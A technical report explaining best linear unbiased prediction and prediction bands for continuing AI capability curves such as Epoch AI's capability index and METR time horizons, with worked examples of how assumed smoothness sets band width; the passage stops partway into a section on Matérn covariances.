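# Predicting the rest of an AI capability curve: best linear unbiased prediction, its bands, and what jumps do to them

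## The problem: a curve seen so far and a band around the rest

A capability curve plots a measure of what AI systems can do, or an input such as training compute, against time or scale. A forecast continues the curve past the last observation and states how far off the continuation may be, usually with a band meant to contain the true values with some probability such as 95%. A standard statistical method for the central line is best linear unbiased prediction, which gives the smallest mean squared error among forecasts that are linear in the observed values and right on average. *The Best Linear Unbiased Estimator for Continuation of a Function* (Goldberg, Ritov and Mandelbaum, 2010) works out this method for smooth curves known only up to some moment and tries it on the calls that reach a bank's call centre over a day. Much of the difficulty in forecasting AI progress comes from having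 only one history to learn from, whereas a call centre produces a new curve every day.

Suppose a forecaster in the summer of 2026 wants to predict what a record-setting model released in the second week of November would score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and to give a range that has a 95% chance of containing that score. The ECI is a single scale of AI ability that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) that each set a record on release, from OpenAI's o1-mini, at 136.64 in September 2024, to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 162.48 on 9 June 2026. The records climb by about 14 points a year and lie close to a straight line.

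A ruler laid along the points gives about 168, but the range around that estimate is harder to determine. Ordinary least squares on the 13 scores gives a 95% interval of 164.8 to 171.0 for 9 November. Epoch AI's interval for 12 November is much wider, 164.47 to 174.05, even though it is only a 90% interval. Both intervals use the same 13 models and the same kind of line. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the November record was 174, which is above the first interval but inside the second.

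### Four kinds of curve

The simplest capability curve tracks scores on a single benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. Each data point is the share of problems one model solved, dated by the model's release. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, Epoch AI reports scores of 1% for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 91% for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a bad model and a terrible one both score near 0%, and a good model and a superb one both score near 100%, so a benchmark distinguishes models only when their scores fall between these extremes.

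A composite index gets round this by joining many benchmarks of different difficulty. Epoch AI fits the ECI with the formula

$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b\,[C_m - D_b])$$

Here $C_m$ is the ability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each data point is one model's estimated $C_m$, based on at least four benchmark results. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and the scale has no maximum. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, the measure described next. All the values come from a single fit, so new results can change old scores. Claude Fable 5's score was 161 when ProPakistani reported its record in June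 and 162.48 in the table of 1 September.

The time horizon comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defined it as the time humans typically need for tasks that an AI completes with 50% success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how each data point is made. Evaluators estimate how long skilled people take over each task, run the AI agent six times on each, fit a logistic curve of success against human time, and read off the duration at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon is therefore in minutes or hours of human work, usually plotted on a logarithmic axis, and does not measure how long the AI itself runs. Nor does a two-hour horizon mean that the AI has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solves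 roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always fails another third. METR also warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks, and by November 2026 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that capabilities had become harder to measure.

Training compute, finally, is an input, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. It is again usually plotted on a logarithmic axis. Each data point is an estimate for one model, and Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to each estimate.

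Forecasters often keep only the models that set a record, as in the opening case. The best score to date then stays flat until a new model beats it. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year and that no later model has led for even a third as long. A forecast of the index for November can therefore mean the best score to date at that point, or the score of a new record-setter if one appears then. Epoch AI's interval is for a new record-setter. On a date when nobody releases one, the best score to date may well be below that interval.

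### A curve as one draw from a random process

A random process specifies which curves can occur and how often. It is like a drawer of sheets, each with one complete curve on it. Someone pulls out a sheet at random and covers everything to the right of a certain date, called the cut point. The forecaster sees the part to the left and knows what kinds of curves the drawer holds and in what proportions.

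Statisticians usually describe a collection of curves by two functions. The mean function gives the average height of the curves at each date. The covariance function gives, for any two dates, how strongly the heights at those dates vary together. It shows, for example, whether a curve that is above average in March tends to be above average in November as well, and by how much. If heights a day apart nearly always agree, sudden breaks are rare. If the agreement persists over many months, the part of a curve seen so far is a good guide to the rest.

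The dots on a chart do not lie exactly on the curve, because each has its own error. Goldberg and colleagues write this as $Y(t) = X(t) + \varepsilon(t)$, where $X$ is the smooth curve, $\varepsilon$ is the noise and $Y$ is the observed value. They use $Y$ before the cut point to forecast $X$ after it.

If the distribution of possible curves is known, the forecaster can weight each curve by how well it agrees with the observations, allowing for noise. The weighted average is the conditional mean. If the process is Gaussian, meaning that the curve's values at any set of dates have a joint normal distribution, this mean is also the best linear unbiased predictor. In that case it is the best of all predictors, including nonlinear ones, as *Sparsely Observed Functional Time Series* (2018) notes. Curves that agree with the data so far still diverge after the last observation, so a forecast needs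 a band even when the distribution is known exactly.

At the call centre, a forecaster can see roughly how curves vary, because every past day provides another one. For AI there is only one curve, so the forecaster has to assume what other possible curves look like. The straight-line fit in the opening case assumes that they are all straight lines, of any height and slope, without bends or breaks, and that the data points scatter independently around them. Ho and colleagues, who extend a trend of this kind with their own index, call the result a naive forecast, which seems fair.

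### Three uncertainties around one number

Published charts of AI progress put shading and error bars around several different things, and the differences are large enough to spoil a forecast.

Measurement error is uncertainty about the score of a model that already exists. Claude Fable 5's score of 162.48 has a 90% interval of 159.33 to 165.76 in Epoch AI's table, because another selection of benchmark results would have given a different number. Time horizons are less precise, partly because METR's suite has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on only five of those. METR puts Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. For Claude Opus 4.6 the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI, which quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The method of calculation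 also matters, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as a reason for changing how Epoch AI computes the index.

Uncertainty about the trend is uncertainty about where the line through the points lies. Thirteen scattered scores do not fix its slope exactly, and a small error in the slope puts the line further off as it extends beyond the data. In the opening case, the 95% interval for the line alone on 9 November is 166.1 to 169.7. METR estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. That interval also describes only the average pace, so an individual model can land well away from the line even if the estimated pace is exactly right. With hundreds of models, the interval for the line would shrink almost to nothing, but individual models would still scatter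 around it as widely as before.

Uncertainty about the future curve includes that scatter, so a prediction band must include it too. In the opening case, the 13 scores scatter around their line with a standard deviation of about 1.16 points, and the line has a standard error of about 0.80 points by 9 November. Together they give $\sqrt{1.16^2 + 0.80^2} \approx 1.41$ points. The 95% multiplier for 13 scores and two fitted quantities is 2.20, so the band reaches 3.1 points either side of 167.9, from 164.8 to 171.0. It is nearly twice as wide as the interval for the line.

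Epoch AI's band is wider still because Epoch treats the 13 scores as estimates. It re-estimates the index on 500 resampled versions of the data, fits a new line to each, adds the scatter of models around that line, and pools the results. The resulting 90% band spans 9.6 points, while the 95% band from least squares spans 6.2. The extra width presumably reflects errors that many models share. If a quirk in the benchmarks raises every recent score together, the points stay close to a line and the error doesn't show in their scatter.

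Charts do not always label their bands correctly. Epoch AI carefully labels the shading around the expected benchmark score at each level of the ECI as a confidence interval for the expected score, and notes that individual models may fall outside it. A reader who mistook that shading for a forecast range would see scores fall outside it far more often than expected. Goldberg and colleagues use "confidence bands" for bands around the unseen continuation of a curve, which this report calls prediction bands. A band for the next published score $Y$ has to be wider than one for the smooth curve $X$, because the published score includes its own measurement error.

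### Coverage, at one date and at all dates

A band's coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside it. A 95% band has the right coverage if, over many forecasts made in the same way, it contains about 95 outcomes in 100. A single miss is little evidence against the band, because one outcome in twenty should miss, and a single hit is even less evidence for it.

Coverage also depends on whether it is counted date by date or over the whole curve. A pointwise 95% band has a 95% chance of containing the outcome at any single date, while a simultaneous 95% band has a 95% chance of containing the whole future curve. If the errors at ten dates are independent, the chance that a pointwise 95% band contains all ten outcomes is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. On a smooth curve the errors at neighbouring dates are correlated, so the chance is between 60% and 95%, depending on the covariance function.

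*Covariate-informed reconstruction of partially observed functional data via factor models* (2023) writes both kinds of band as the prediction plus or minus $q \times \omega(t)$, where $\omega(t)$ is the standard deviation of the error at time $t$ and $q$ is a single multiplier. For a Gaussian process, $q$ is 1.96 for a pointwise 95% band and about 2.80 for a simultaneous one over ten independent dates, which makes the simultaneous band about 43% wider. Goldberg and colleagues build simultaneous bands for a whole curve by computing joint intervals at a finite set of dates and then bounding how much a smooth curve can vary between them.

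A pointwise band is enough for someone who must give one number for one week in November, but someone who will check the index every month for two years, and act the first time it leaves the band, needs a simultaneous band. Epoch AI takes the 5th and 95th percentiles separately at each date, so its band is pointwise.

### How a smooth forecast fails

The calculations so far assume that the true curve is somewhere in the drawer. AI's record offers four ways for it not to be.

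- A jump is a sudden change in level, such as the one-off rise that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found on three of four measures when reasoning models arrived.
- A slope change is a lasting change in pace without a change in level, and Epoch AI dates one to April 2024, when growth in the best ECI score sped up by about 90%.
- Saturation is the flattening of a benchmark curve near its maximum, which according to Epoch AI tends to come within one to three years.
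- A change of the measuring instrument moves the numbers while the models stay the same, as when METR's new task suite and testing software cut one GPT-4 estimate by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

If records came from a straight line with independent Gaussian scatter, a theorem guarantees that the 95% band from 164.8 to 171.0 would contain exactly 95% of outcomes. A call centre can check its band by counting the days on which the outcome fell inside it. A forecaster of AI progress can't rely on the theorem, because nobody knows that the line is straight, and doesn't have many earlier histories to count. The forecaster has to assume something instead, and the width of the band depends heavily on that assumption.

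## How the best linear unbiased predictor continues a curve

Suppose for now that a forecaster knows the mean function and covariance function of the curves in the drawer. The forecaster can then use algebra to continue a partly observed curve, and an example with two dates shows most of that algebra.

### Two dates

In this example, the possible curves of an ability index average 50 points today and 70 points a year from now. Today's values have a variance of 100 (a standard deviation of 10), and next year's have a variance of 144 (a standard deviation of 12). Their covariance is 96, so their correlation is $96/(10 \times 12) = 0.8$. Today's observed score is 60, ten points above average, and for simplicity we assume it has no measurement error.

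Any forecast that is linear in today's score $z_1$ and right on average has the form $70 + c\,(z_1 - 50)$. The number $c$ is how much of today's lead the forecaster carries forward. The mean squared error of such a forecast, over all the curves in the drawer, is

$$144 - 192c + 100c^2 = 51.84 + 100\,(c - 0.96)^2$$

The mean squared error is smallest at $c = 0.96$, the covariance divided by today's variance. The best linear unbiased prediction is therefore $70 + 0.96 \times 10 = 79.6$. Its mean squared error is 51.84, so the standard deviation of the error is 7.2 points, compared with 12 without today's score. If the errors are normal, 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, which gives a 95% prediction interval from about 65.5 to 93.7.

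Simpler rules correspond to other values of $c$. A forecaster who assumes that the curve will keep its ten-point lead is using $c = 1$, which gives a typical error of 7.21 points, hardly more than with the best $c$. Assuming instead that a curve one standard deviation above average today will stay one standard deviation above average next year means using $c = 1.2$, which raises the typical error to 7.59 points.

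Measurement error lowers the weight. If today's score had an error variance of 25, the forecaster would divide by 125 instead of 100. The weight would fall to 0.768 and the prediction to 77.7, while the standard deviation of the prediction error would rise to 8.4.

### Any number of dates

With many observed scores and several future dates, the same calculation runs on vectors. Let $z_1$ hold the observed scores and $z_2$ the future values, with averages $m_1$ and $m_2$. The matrix $R_{11}$ holds the variances and covariances of the observed scores, $R_{22}$ those of the future values, and $R_{21}$ the covariance of each future value with each observed score ($R_{12}$ is $R_{21}$ transposed). The best linear unbiased predictor (BLUP) is

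$$\hat z_2 = m_2 + R_{21}R_{11}^{+}(z_1 - m_1)$$

The last bracket measures how far each observed score lies from its average. Multiplying by $R_{11}^{+}$ avoids double-counting scores that carry nearly the same information, such as two scores a week apart. The superscript plus marks the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse where one exists and still works when some observed values are exact combinations of others. Multiplying by $R_{21}$ converts the corrected deviations into predicted deviations at the future dates. With one observed and one future value, $R_{21}R_{11}^{+}$ is $96/100$. Independent measurement error adds to the variances in $R_{11}$ but does not change $R_{21}$.

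The formula is older than its use on curves. Robinson (1991), in *That BLUP Is a Good Thing*, traces it to Henderson's work on animal breeding. Henderson wanted to predict the genetic merits of dairy bulls from their daughters' milk yields. He published the equations in 1950, and as far as Robinson knew, Goldberger was the first to use the name, in 1962. Robinson also shows that the Kalman filter, which tracks a signal through noisy readings, and kriging, which estimates ore reserves from drill samples, are cases of BLUP.

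"Unbiased" means that the predictions are right on average over the whole drawer, not for each kind of curve. In Robinson's example, true IQ has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and an intelligence test has an error of 10 points, so the best estimate for someone who scores 130 is 120.8. People whose true IQ is 130 get estimates that are too low on average. The same happens to exceptional capability curves. If the two dates above follow a joint normal distribution, the curves that will reach 94 next year average 66 today, and the predictions for them average only 85.4. If AI progress is an outlier among the curves that a forecaster thought possible, BLUP will tend to underestimate it.

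### Why no other linear rule does better

The proof rests on one fact, which is that the BLUP's errors are uncorrelated with everything the forecaster has observed. The covariance between the error $z_2 - \hat z_2$ and the observed scores is

$$R_{21} - R_{21}R_{11}^{+}R_{11} = 0$$

The two terms cancel because $R_{11}^{+}R_{11}$ removes only combinations of scores that never vary, and such combinations have no covariance with future scores.

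Now take any rival that is also linear and unbiased. It must equal the BLUP plus some extra term $M(z_1 - m_1)$, where $M$ is a fixed matrix and the extra term averages zero. The BLUP's error and the extra term are uncorrelated, so at each future date their mean squares simply add:

$$\text{rival's mean squared error} = \text{BLUP's mean squared error} + \text{variance of the extra term}$$

A variance cannot be negative, so the rival predictor is never better, and it is equally good only if the extra term is always zero, in which case it is the BLUP. In the two-date example, the variance of the extra term is $100\,(c - 0.96)^2$. Goldberg and colleagues use this argument for curves, and Robinson gives a version for general linear models that is due to Harville. Both versions require the right means and covariances, but not a normal distribution.

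### From a list of scores to a curve

The vector formula predicts only at the dates on its list, and it ignores the fact that the scores lie along a smooth curve. Goldberg and colleagues therefore assume that every curve in the drawer is the mean function plus a few fixed shapes in varying amounts:

$$X(t) = \mu(t) + h_1\phi_1(t) + \dots + h_p\phi_p(t)$$

All curves share the same shapes $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_p$. Smooth curves $X$ differ only in their coefficients $h_1, \dots, h_p$, which are random, average zero and are uncorrelated with one another. The observed scores are $X$ plus noise, as before. The published version, *Predicting the continuation of a function with applications to call center data* (Goldberg, Ritov and Mandelbaum, 2014), considers only one or two shapes for a whole day of calls.

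The forecaster smooths each past curve, averages the smoothed curves to get $\mu$, and takes as shapes the patterns that account for most of the variation around $\mu$ (the principal components). The forecaster then chooses the number of shapes that predicts best on past curves held out of the fit. Goldberg and colleagues write the mean and the shapes in B-splines, which are polynomial pieces that join smoothly at fixed points called knots. Splines are convenient because a standard algorithm can split the mean and the shapes at the cut point without estimating them again.

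They then set five criteria for the prediction:

1. It is a linear function of the observed part of the curve.
2. Its average at each later date equals the mean function.
3. It has the smallest mean squared error of all predictions that meet the first two criteria.
4. It belongs to the same family of splines as the later part of the curve.
5. If there is no noise, the observed part and the prediction together form a single curve in that family, with no break or kink at the cut point that the family does not allow.

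The first three conditions define a BLUP for any kind of data, and the other two are specific to continuing a curve. Goldberg and colleagues prove that exactly one predictor meets all five. It applies the same vector formula to the curve's spline coefficients instead of to scores.

In practice the calculation has two steps. The forecaster estimates the coefficients $h$ from the beginning of the curve, then multiplies them by the later parts of the shapes. Suppose there is only one shape, a lead over the average curve that grows in proportion to time, so that $X(t) = \mu(t) + h\,t$ with $t$ in quarters. Across the drawer $h$ has a variance of 1, and each observed score has a noise variance of 4. Over the first three quarters a new curve is 2, 5 and 8 points above average. Ordinary least squares would estimate

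$$h = \frac{1 \times 2 + 2 \times 5 + 3 \times 8}{1^2 + 2^2 + 3^2} = \frac{36}{14} \approx 2.57$$

The BLUP adds the ratio of the two variances, $4/1$, to the denominator and gets $36/18 = 2$. It therefore predicts that the curve will be $2 \times 6 = 12$ points above average in the sixth quarter, whereas least squares would predict 15.4 points.

With several shapes the two steps are

$$\hat h = (A_1'A_1 + \sigma^2L^{-1})^{-1}A_1'(y_1 - \mu_1), \qquad \hat x_2 = \mu_2 + A_2\hat h$$

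Here $y_1$ is the observed beginning of the curve, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the two parts of the mean function, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two parts of the shapes. The diagonal matrix $L$ holds the variances of the coefficients, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, and the prime marks a transpose. This form is also quick to compute, because the only matrix to invert has one row per shape.

The two parts join smoothly because the same $\hat h$ applies on both sides of the cut point. The prediction continues the fitted curve, which matches the observed curve when there is no noise. With noise, the prediction need not start at the last observation. In the example, the observed curve is 8 points above average in the third quarter, but the fitted lead is only 6, so the forecast starts at 6. If the model holds, it is correct for a forecast of AI scores to start below the newest record, though this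 may look like a mistake on a chart, because part of that record's height is probably luck.

The enlarged denominator has the same algebraic structure as in ridge regression, which stabilises regression estimates by shrinking them towards zero. Goldberg and colleagues point out that a ridge analyst picks the added number to trade some bias for less variance, whereas here it comes from the model's variances. With the right variances, the prediction is unbiased in the sense of the second criterion. When $\sigma^2$ is unknown, they choose the value that best predicts past curves, which is also how people often choose a ridge penalty.

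The same number can also be read as a Bayesian estimate. Before the new curve begins, the forecaster's estimate of $h$ is 0, with a variance of 1. The data alone give 2.57, with a variance of $4/14$. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives $(3.5 \times 2.57 + 1 \times 0)/4.5 = 2$, which is the BLUP. The method is empirical Bayes because the prior distribution of $h$ comes from past curves.

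### The width of the band

The covariance matrix of the BLUP's errors follows from its formula. Since the errors are uncorrelated with the observed scores, they are also uncorrelated with the prediction, so the variation of the future splits into a predicted part and a remainder:

$$\text{Cov}(z_2 - \hat z_2) = R_{22} - R_{21}R_{11}^{+}R_{12}$$

For the two dates this is $144 - 96^2/100 = 51.84$, as before. Along the diagonal stand the error variances at each future date, and the square root of each, times 1.96, gives half the width of a pointwise 95% band for a Gaussian process. The other entries show how errors at different dates go together, which matters for a simultaneous band. (In the corresponding formula for splines, the 2010 preprint uses the covariance of the noisy curve throughout the subtracted term. The preprint's own equation for the prediction implies that only $R_{11}$ should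 include noise.)

The observed scores $z_1$ do not appear in this formula. If the process is Gaussian and its covariance is known, the width of the band depends on when the forecaster observed the curve and how noisy the observations were, but not on the scores themselves. Suppose today's score had been 90 instead of 60. A score of 90 is four standard deviations above average, and about one curve in 30,000 gets that high. The prediction would rise to 108.4 and the interval would move to 94.3–122.5, with the same width as before. Most people would then suspect that the curve came from a different population than the one assumed, but the calculation makes no allowance for that.

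The width depends on when the observation is made. If the single observation came later, at a date whose correlation with the target was 0.95 instead of 0.8, the standard deviation of the error would drop from 7.2 to 3.7. A forecaster can calculate this before collecting any data.

A surprising past can widen the band only if the forecaster lets it change the covariance. This happens to a small extent in the least-squares interval for the November ECI record, where the scatter is estimated from the scores, so more ragged scores would have widened the interval. Estimating the covariance also adds uncertainty. According to Robinson, using estimated variances generally doesn't require changing the predictions, but it does require adjusting their stated precision, much as Student's t-test adjusts for an estimated variance. He adds that people sometimes skip this adjustment. One remedy he describes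 is to list a few plausible sets of variances, compute the BLUP under each, and mix the results according to how well each set fits the data. A band from such a mixture can widen after a surprise, because the surprise gives more weight to the larger variances.

### Where the Gaussian assumption comes in

The prediction of 79.6 and its typical error of 7.2, taken over all curves in the drawer, depend only on the means and covariances. The interval from 65.5 to 93.7 also depends on the assumption that the distribution is Gaussian. If only the means and covariances are known, the best general guarantee is Chebyshev's inequality, by which at least 95% of errors lie within 4.47 standard deviations. The interval would then run from about 47 to 112. The Gaussian assumption therefore makes the interval less than half as wide as it would have to be to hold for every distribution with the same means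 and covariances.

The Gaussian assumption also makes the standard deviation of the error the same whatever the observed score. Suppose instead that the two scores have the same means and covariances but follow a joint t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails. The BLUP is unchanged. After a score of 60 the standard deviation of the error is still 7.2, but after a score of 90 it is 15.7. A score that far from average suggests that the curve is one of the more variable ones, so its future is less certain. For a process like this, the Gaussian band would be much too narrow when past scores were furthest from average.

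### Two ways to cover the whole future

A pointwise band follows from the error variances. The 2010 preprint adapts a technique by Knafl, Sacks and Ylvisaker to construct a band that should contain the entire continuation, again for a Gaussian process.

The forecaster first divides the error at each date by its standard deviation, so that all dates are on the same scale, and picks a grid made up of the knots and a few evenly spaced dates between them. The forecaster then finds a multiplier $z_\delta$ that the largest scaled error on the grid exceeds with a probability of at most $\delta$, which is 5% for a 95% band. The forecaster can find this multiplier by simulation, but it is quicker to use an upper limit on that probability. A curve that is outside the band at some grid date must either start outside it or cross from inside to outside between two neighbouring grid dates. Adding up the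 probabilities of those events gives an upper limit on the chance that the curve is outside the band at any grid date, and this requires only the correlations between neighbouring dates.

Between two knots of the spline, the error is a polynomial, and its values at the grid dates determine it completely. Four values determine a cubic, for instance. If all four are within their limits, the cubic can go only so far beyond those limits between grid dates, and the band widens there by just enough to contain it. When the error variance is constant between the knots, the band for a cubic is up to 63% wider between grid dates than at them, although few actual curves would need the extra width. The true coverage is therefore above the stated level, as Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge.

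They also propose a simpler band, the only one kept in the 2014 article. The band is $\hat X_2(t) \pm C\hat D(t)$, where $\hat D(t)$ is the conditional standard deviation and $C$ is set from errors in predicting past curves. In the preprint's version, the forecaster splits the past curves into groups, predicts each group from the others, and finds the smallest $C$ that would have kept more than 95% of the held-out curves inside the band. The final $C$ is the median over the groups. The 95% condition can apply at each date separately, which gives a pointwise band, or along the whole continuation, which gives a simultaneous one. Because the held-out curves include noise, this band is for noisy observations, whereas the theoretical one is for the smooth curve beneath them.

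Scaling by past mistakes corrects a band that is too narrow or too wide on average, even if the process isn't Gaussian. Goldberg and colleagues offer no proof that this works and rely on its performance on call-centre data. The method requires many past curves. If 20 past curves are split into five groups of four, "more than 95%" of a group means all four curves. The pointwise and simultaneous multipliers are then the same, and each group's multiplier depends only on its worst miss. A band set by the worst of four comparable curves contains the whole of a fifth only about 80% of the time. The rescaling also can't make the band wider for one new curve than for another with the same cut point, because $C$ and $\hat D(t)$ are the same for both.

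### Curves that no short list of shapes can describe

All of this assumes a finite number of shapes. The preprint leaves open the case where the curves need infinitely many, because $R_{11}$ then has no well-behaved inverse. The variances of successive shapes shrink towards zero and the predictor divides by them, so a tiny error in the estimated covariance of a very fine wiggle can cause a large error in the forecast.

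Yao, Müller and Wang had already worked out in 2005 how to recover whole curves from a few noisy readings each. As *Sparsely Observed Functional Time Series* describes, their method, PACE, pools the readings from all curves and smooths them to estimate the covariance. It represents each curve with a limited number of shapes defined over the whole period, and replaces each shape's unknown coefficient with its conditional expectation. If the process is Gaussian and the forecaster keeps all the shapes, PACE gives the same conditional mean as the BLUP. The results differ when the forecaster keeps only a few estimated shapes, and Goldberg and colleagues note that PACE was not designed for continuing a curve.

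Kraus (2015), in *Components and completion of partially observed functional data*, worked with heart-rate recordings that had gaps. He used a ridge, which adds a small number $\alpha$ to every variance before dividing so that no divisor is close to zero, and let $\alpha$ shrink as the number of recorded curves grows. He proved that the result approaches the best linear prediction, provided this prediction is a weighted average of the observed values, with weights spread over the observed period.

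Kneip and Liebl (2017) showed in *On the Optimal Reconstruction of Partially Observed Functional Data* that this condition usually fails. Their argument is that, at the cut point, the best prediction of a noise-free curve is its last observed value. A weighted average over a stretch of time cannot reproduce the value at a single instant, because all the weight would have to sit on one point. The extreme case is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose future steps are independent of its past. Its last value is the best prediction for every later date, and the rest of the curve does not improve it.

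Kneip and Liebl therefore allow any linear rule whose predictions have finite variance. They show that the best of these is

$$\hat X(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \xi_k\,\frac{\text{Cov}(X(u), \xi_k)}{\lambda_k}$$

for curves measured as deviations from their mean. Here $\xi_k$ is the amount of the $k$-th shape in the observed part of the curve and $\lambda_k$ is its variance. Each term is an ordinary regression of the future value $X(u)$ on one coefficient, like the 0.96 in the two-date example. A computer has to stop the sum somewhere, and a shortened sum no longer meets the last observed value exactly, which puts an artificial jump at the cut point. Kneip and Liebl remove it by anchoring the prediction to the observed value there.

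Kraus and Stefanucci (2020), in *Ridge reconstruction of partially observed functional data is asymptotically optimal*, proved that ridge reconstruction approaches the best linear prediction even without Kraus's original condition. They checked this on simulated processes, including Brownian motion observed over the first half of an interval. As the training sample grew from 50 to 400 curves, the ridge's error fell towards the theoretical minimum. For Brownian motion, this minimum is large because the error variance grows in proportion to the time since the cut point, and more training data cannot reduce it.

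Factor models let the number of shapes grow with the amount of data and separate signal from noise without smoothing the curves first. *Covariate-informed reconstruction of partially observed functional data via factor models* also uses related curves that are fully observed, such as temperatures at a second weather station. In one simulation with 100 complete training curves, the largest error along a curve averaged 0.24 for the factor method, 0.32 for PACE and 0.40 for Kneip and Liebl's method. Adding a related curve cut the factor method's error to 0.21. PACE did worse than the BLUP on the call-centre data, so the ranking of methods seems to depend on the curves.

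The same work tests simultaneous bands whose multiplier comes from the largest scaled error on each complete past curve. The simulated curves were Gaussian, which is a very favourable case for forecasting. With 100 complete curves, the 95% bands contained 93% to 95% of new curves, and with 50 they contained 88% to 93%. One likely reason for the shortfall is that the multiplier is based on errors from the same curves used to fit the predictor, which makes those errors a little too small.

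Unless the covariance is known in advance, these methods learn how the early part of a curve relates to the late part from curves that show both. In Kneip and Liebl's electricity-price data, no single curve covered the points farthest apart, so they predict a short stretch, treat the prediction as data, and then predict the next stretch, with a limit on how far the errors can build up. This still requires many overlapping fragments that together cover the whole range, but the history of AI is a single fragment that stops today.

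## How the assumed smoothness sets the width of the band

Without past curves, a forecaster of AI progress has to assume a covariance function or estimate it from the one curve being forecast. Four common assumptions, applied to the same record, give 95% bands of very different widths. Two years ahead, the widest is eleven times as wide as the narrowest.

### Four ways to continue one record

A hypothetical ability index has risen at a roughly steady pace for four years, with 17 quarterly scores. To compare the assumptions fairly, we suppose that under each of them a forecaster who knew the current trend exactly would have a typical error (a standard deviation) of 1 point when predicting one quarter ahead.

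The simplest assumption is a straight line plus independent noise, as in the opening ECI forecast. Each score misses the line by about 1 point, and a miss in one quarter has no effect on the next. The error grows with the horizon only because the forecaster has to estimate the line. For a score $h$ years ahead, the error variance is

$$1 + \frac{1}{17} + \frac{(h+2)^2}{25.5}$$

Here $h+2$ is the distance in years from the middle of the record, and 25.5 is the sum of the squared distances of the 17 dates from that middle. The typical error is 1.19 points one year ahead and 1.30 points two years ahead.

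A random walk with drift makes every surprise permanent. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use it for the logarithm of a technology's cost. Each value equals the previous one plus a constant drift and a random shock, so the forecast starts from the latest value and adds the average past gain. If the shocks have variance $s^2$ per year and the record lasts $T$ years, the error variance is

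$$s^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{T}\right)$$

The first term adds up the future shocks. The second comes from error in the drift estimate, which is the last score minus the first, divided by $T$. This estimate has variance $s^2/T$, and extrapolating $h$ years ahead multiplies its error by $h$. The scores in between cancel out, so testing more models within the same four years would not make the drift estimate more precise. With $s^2 = 4$, the typical error is 2.24 points at one year and 3.46 at two.

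Farmer and Lafond also let part of each shock carry over into the next period. If half of each shock carries over and the drift is known, the forecast error variance at long horizons is 1.8 times that of a plain random walk whose steps have the same variance.

In an integrated random walk, each quarter's gain equals the previous quarter's gain plus a random change of about 1 point. Each change carries into every later quarter's gain, so the variance of the forecast error after $q$ quarters is $1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + q^2$. The typical error is 5.5 points after four quarters and 14.3 after eight, and at long horizons it grows as $q^{1.5}$.

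Finally, departures from the trend may persist for a while and then fade. A stationary process, whose covariance depends only on the time $\tau$ between two dates, behaves this way if the covariance dies away as $\tau$ grows. Suppose the forecaster knows the trend line and the departures have covariance $v\,e^{-\tau/\ell}$, with $\ell$ equal to one year. The error variance at horizon $h$ is then $v(1 - e^{-2h/\ell})$, with $v \approx 2.54$ to match the other cases. The typical error is 1.48 points at one year and 1.58 at two, and it never exceeds 1.59.

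| Assumption | How the error grows | 95% band at one year | 95% band at two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, independent noise | slowly, through the fitted line | ±2.3 | ±2.5 |
| Known line, fading departures | up to a ceiling | ±2.9 | ±3.1 |
| Random walk with drift | as $h^{0.5}$ at first, later as $h$ | ±4.4 | ±6.8 |
| Integrated random walk | roughly as $h^{1.5}$ | ±10.7 | ±28.0 |

A record of this length may be too short to choose among them. Farmer and Lafond's cost series often had only 15 or 20 points, and they judged most of the series much too short for the usual tests that separate a random walk from a line with noise. They preferred the random walk because it forecast better, especially at short horizons. The section on long records of compute and other technologies describes their test of the random walk's error formula.

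Assuming stationarity needs care when a curve is rising, because the forecast can fall back toward the mean. Ambrogioni (2023), in *Stationarity without mean reversion in improper Gaussian processes*, shows informally that every stationary process whose covariance has a finite total over all time gaps eventually returns to its mean when extrapolated. Most commonly used covariance functions are of this kind. If a forecaster gives the index a constant mean of 150, and the latest score is 162, the exponential covariance above predicts 154.4 in a year and 151.6 in two. A forecaster can produce such a forecast unintentionally by using software that defaults to a constant mean. Using a straight line as the mean function prevents the fall, but the forecast then returns to that line. Ambrogioni instead constructs processes with no fixed mean to return to, the simplest of which is a random walk without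 a starting point.

### Smoothness as a single number

The Matérn family of covariance functions lets a forecaster set smoothness directly, through a parameter $\nu$. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, give the rule that a Matérn process has $k$ derivatives (in the mean-square sense) exactly when $\nu$ is greater than $k$. For three values of $\nu$ the correlation between dates $\tau$ apart is simple:

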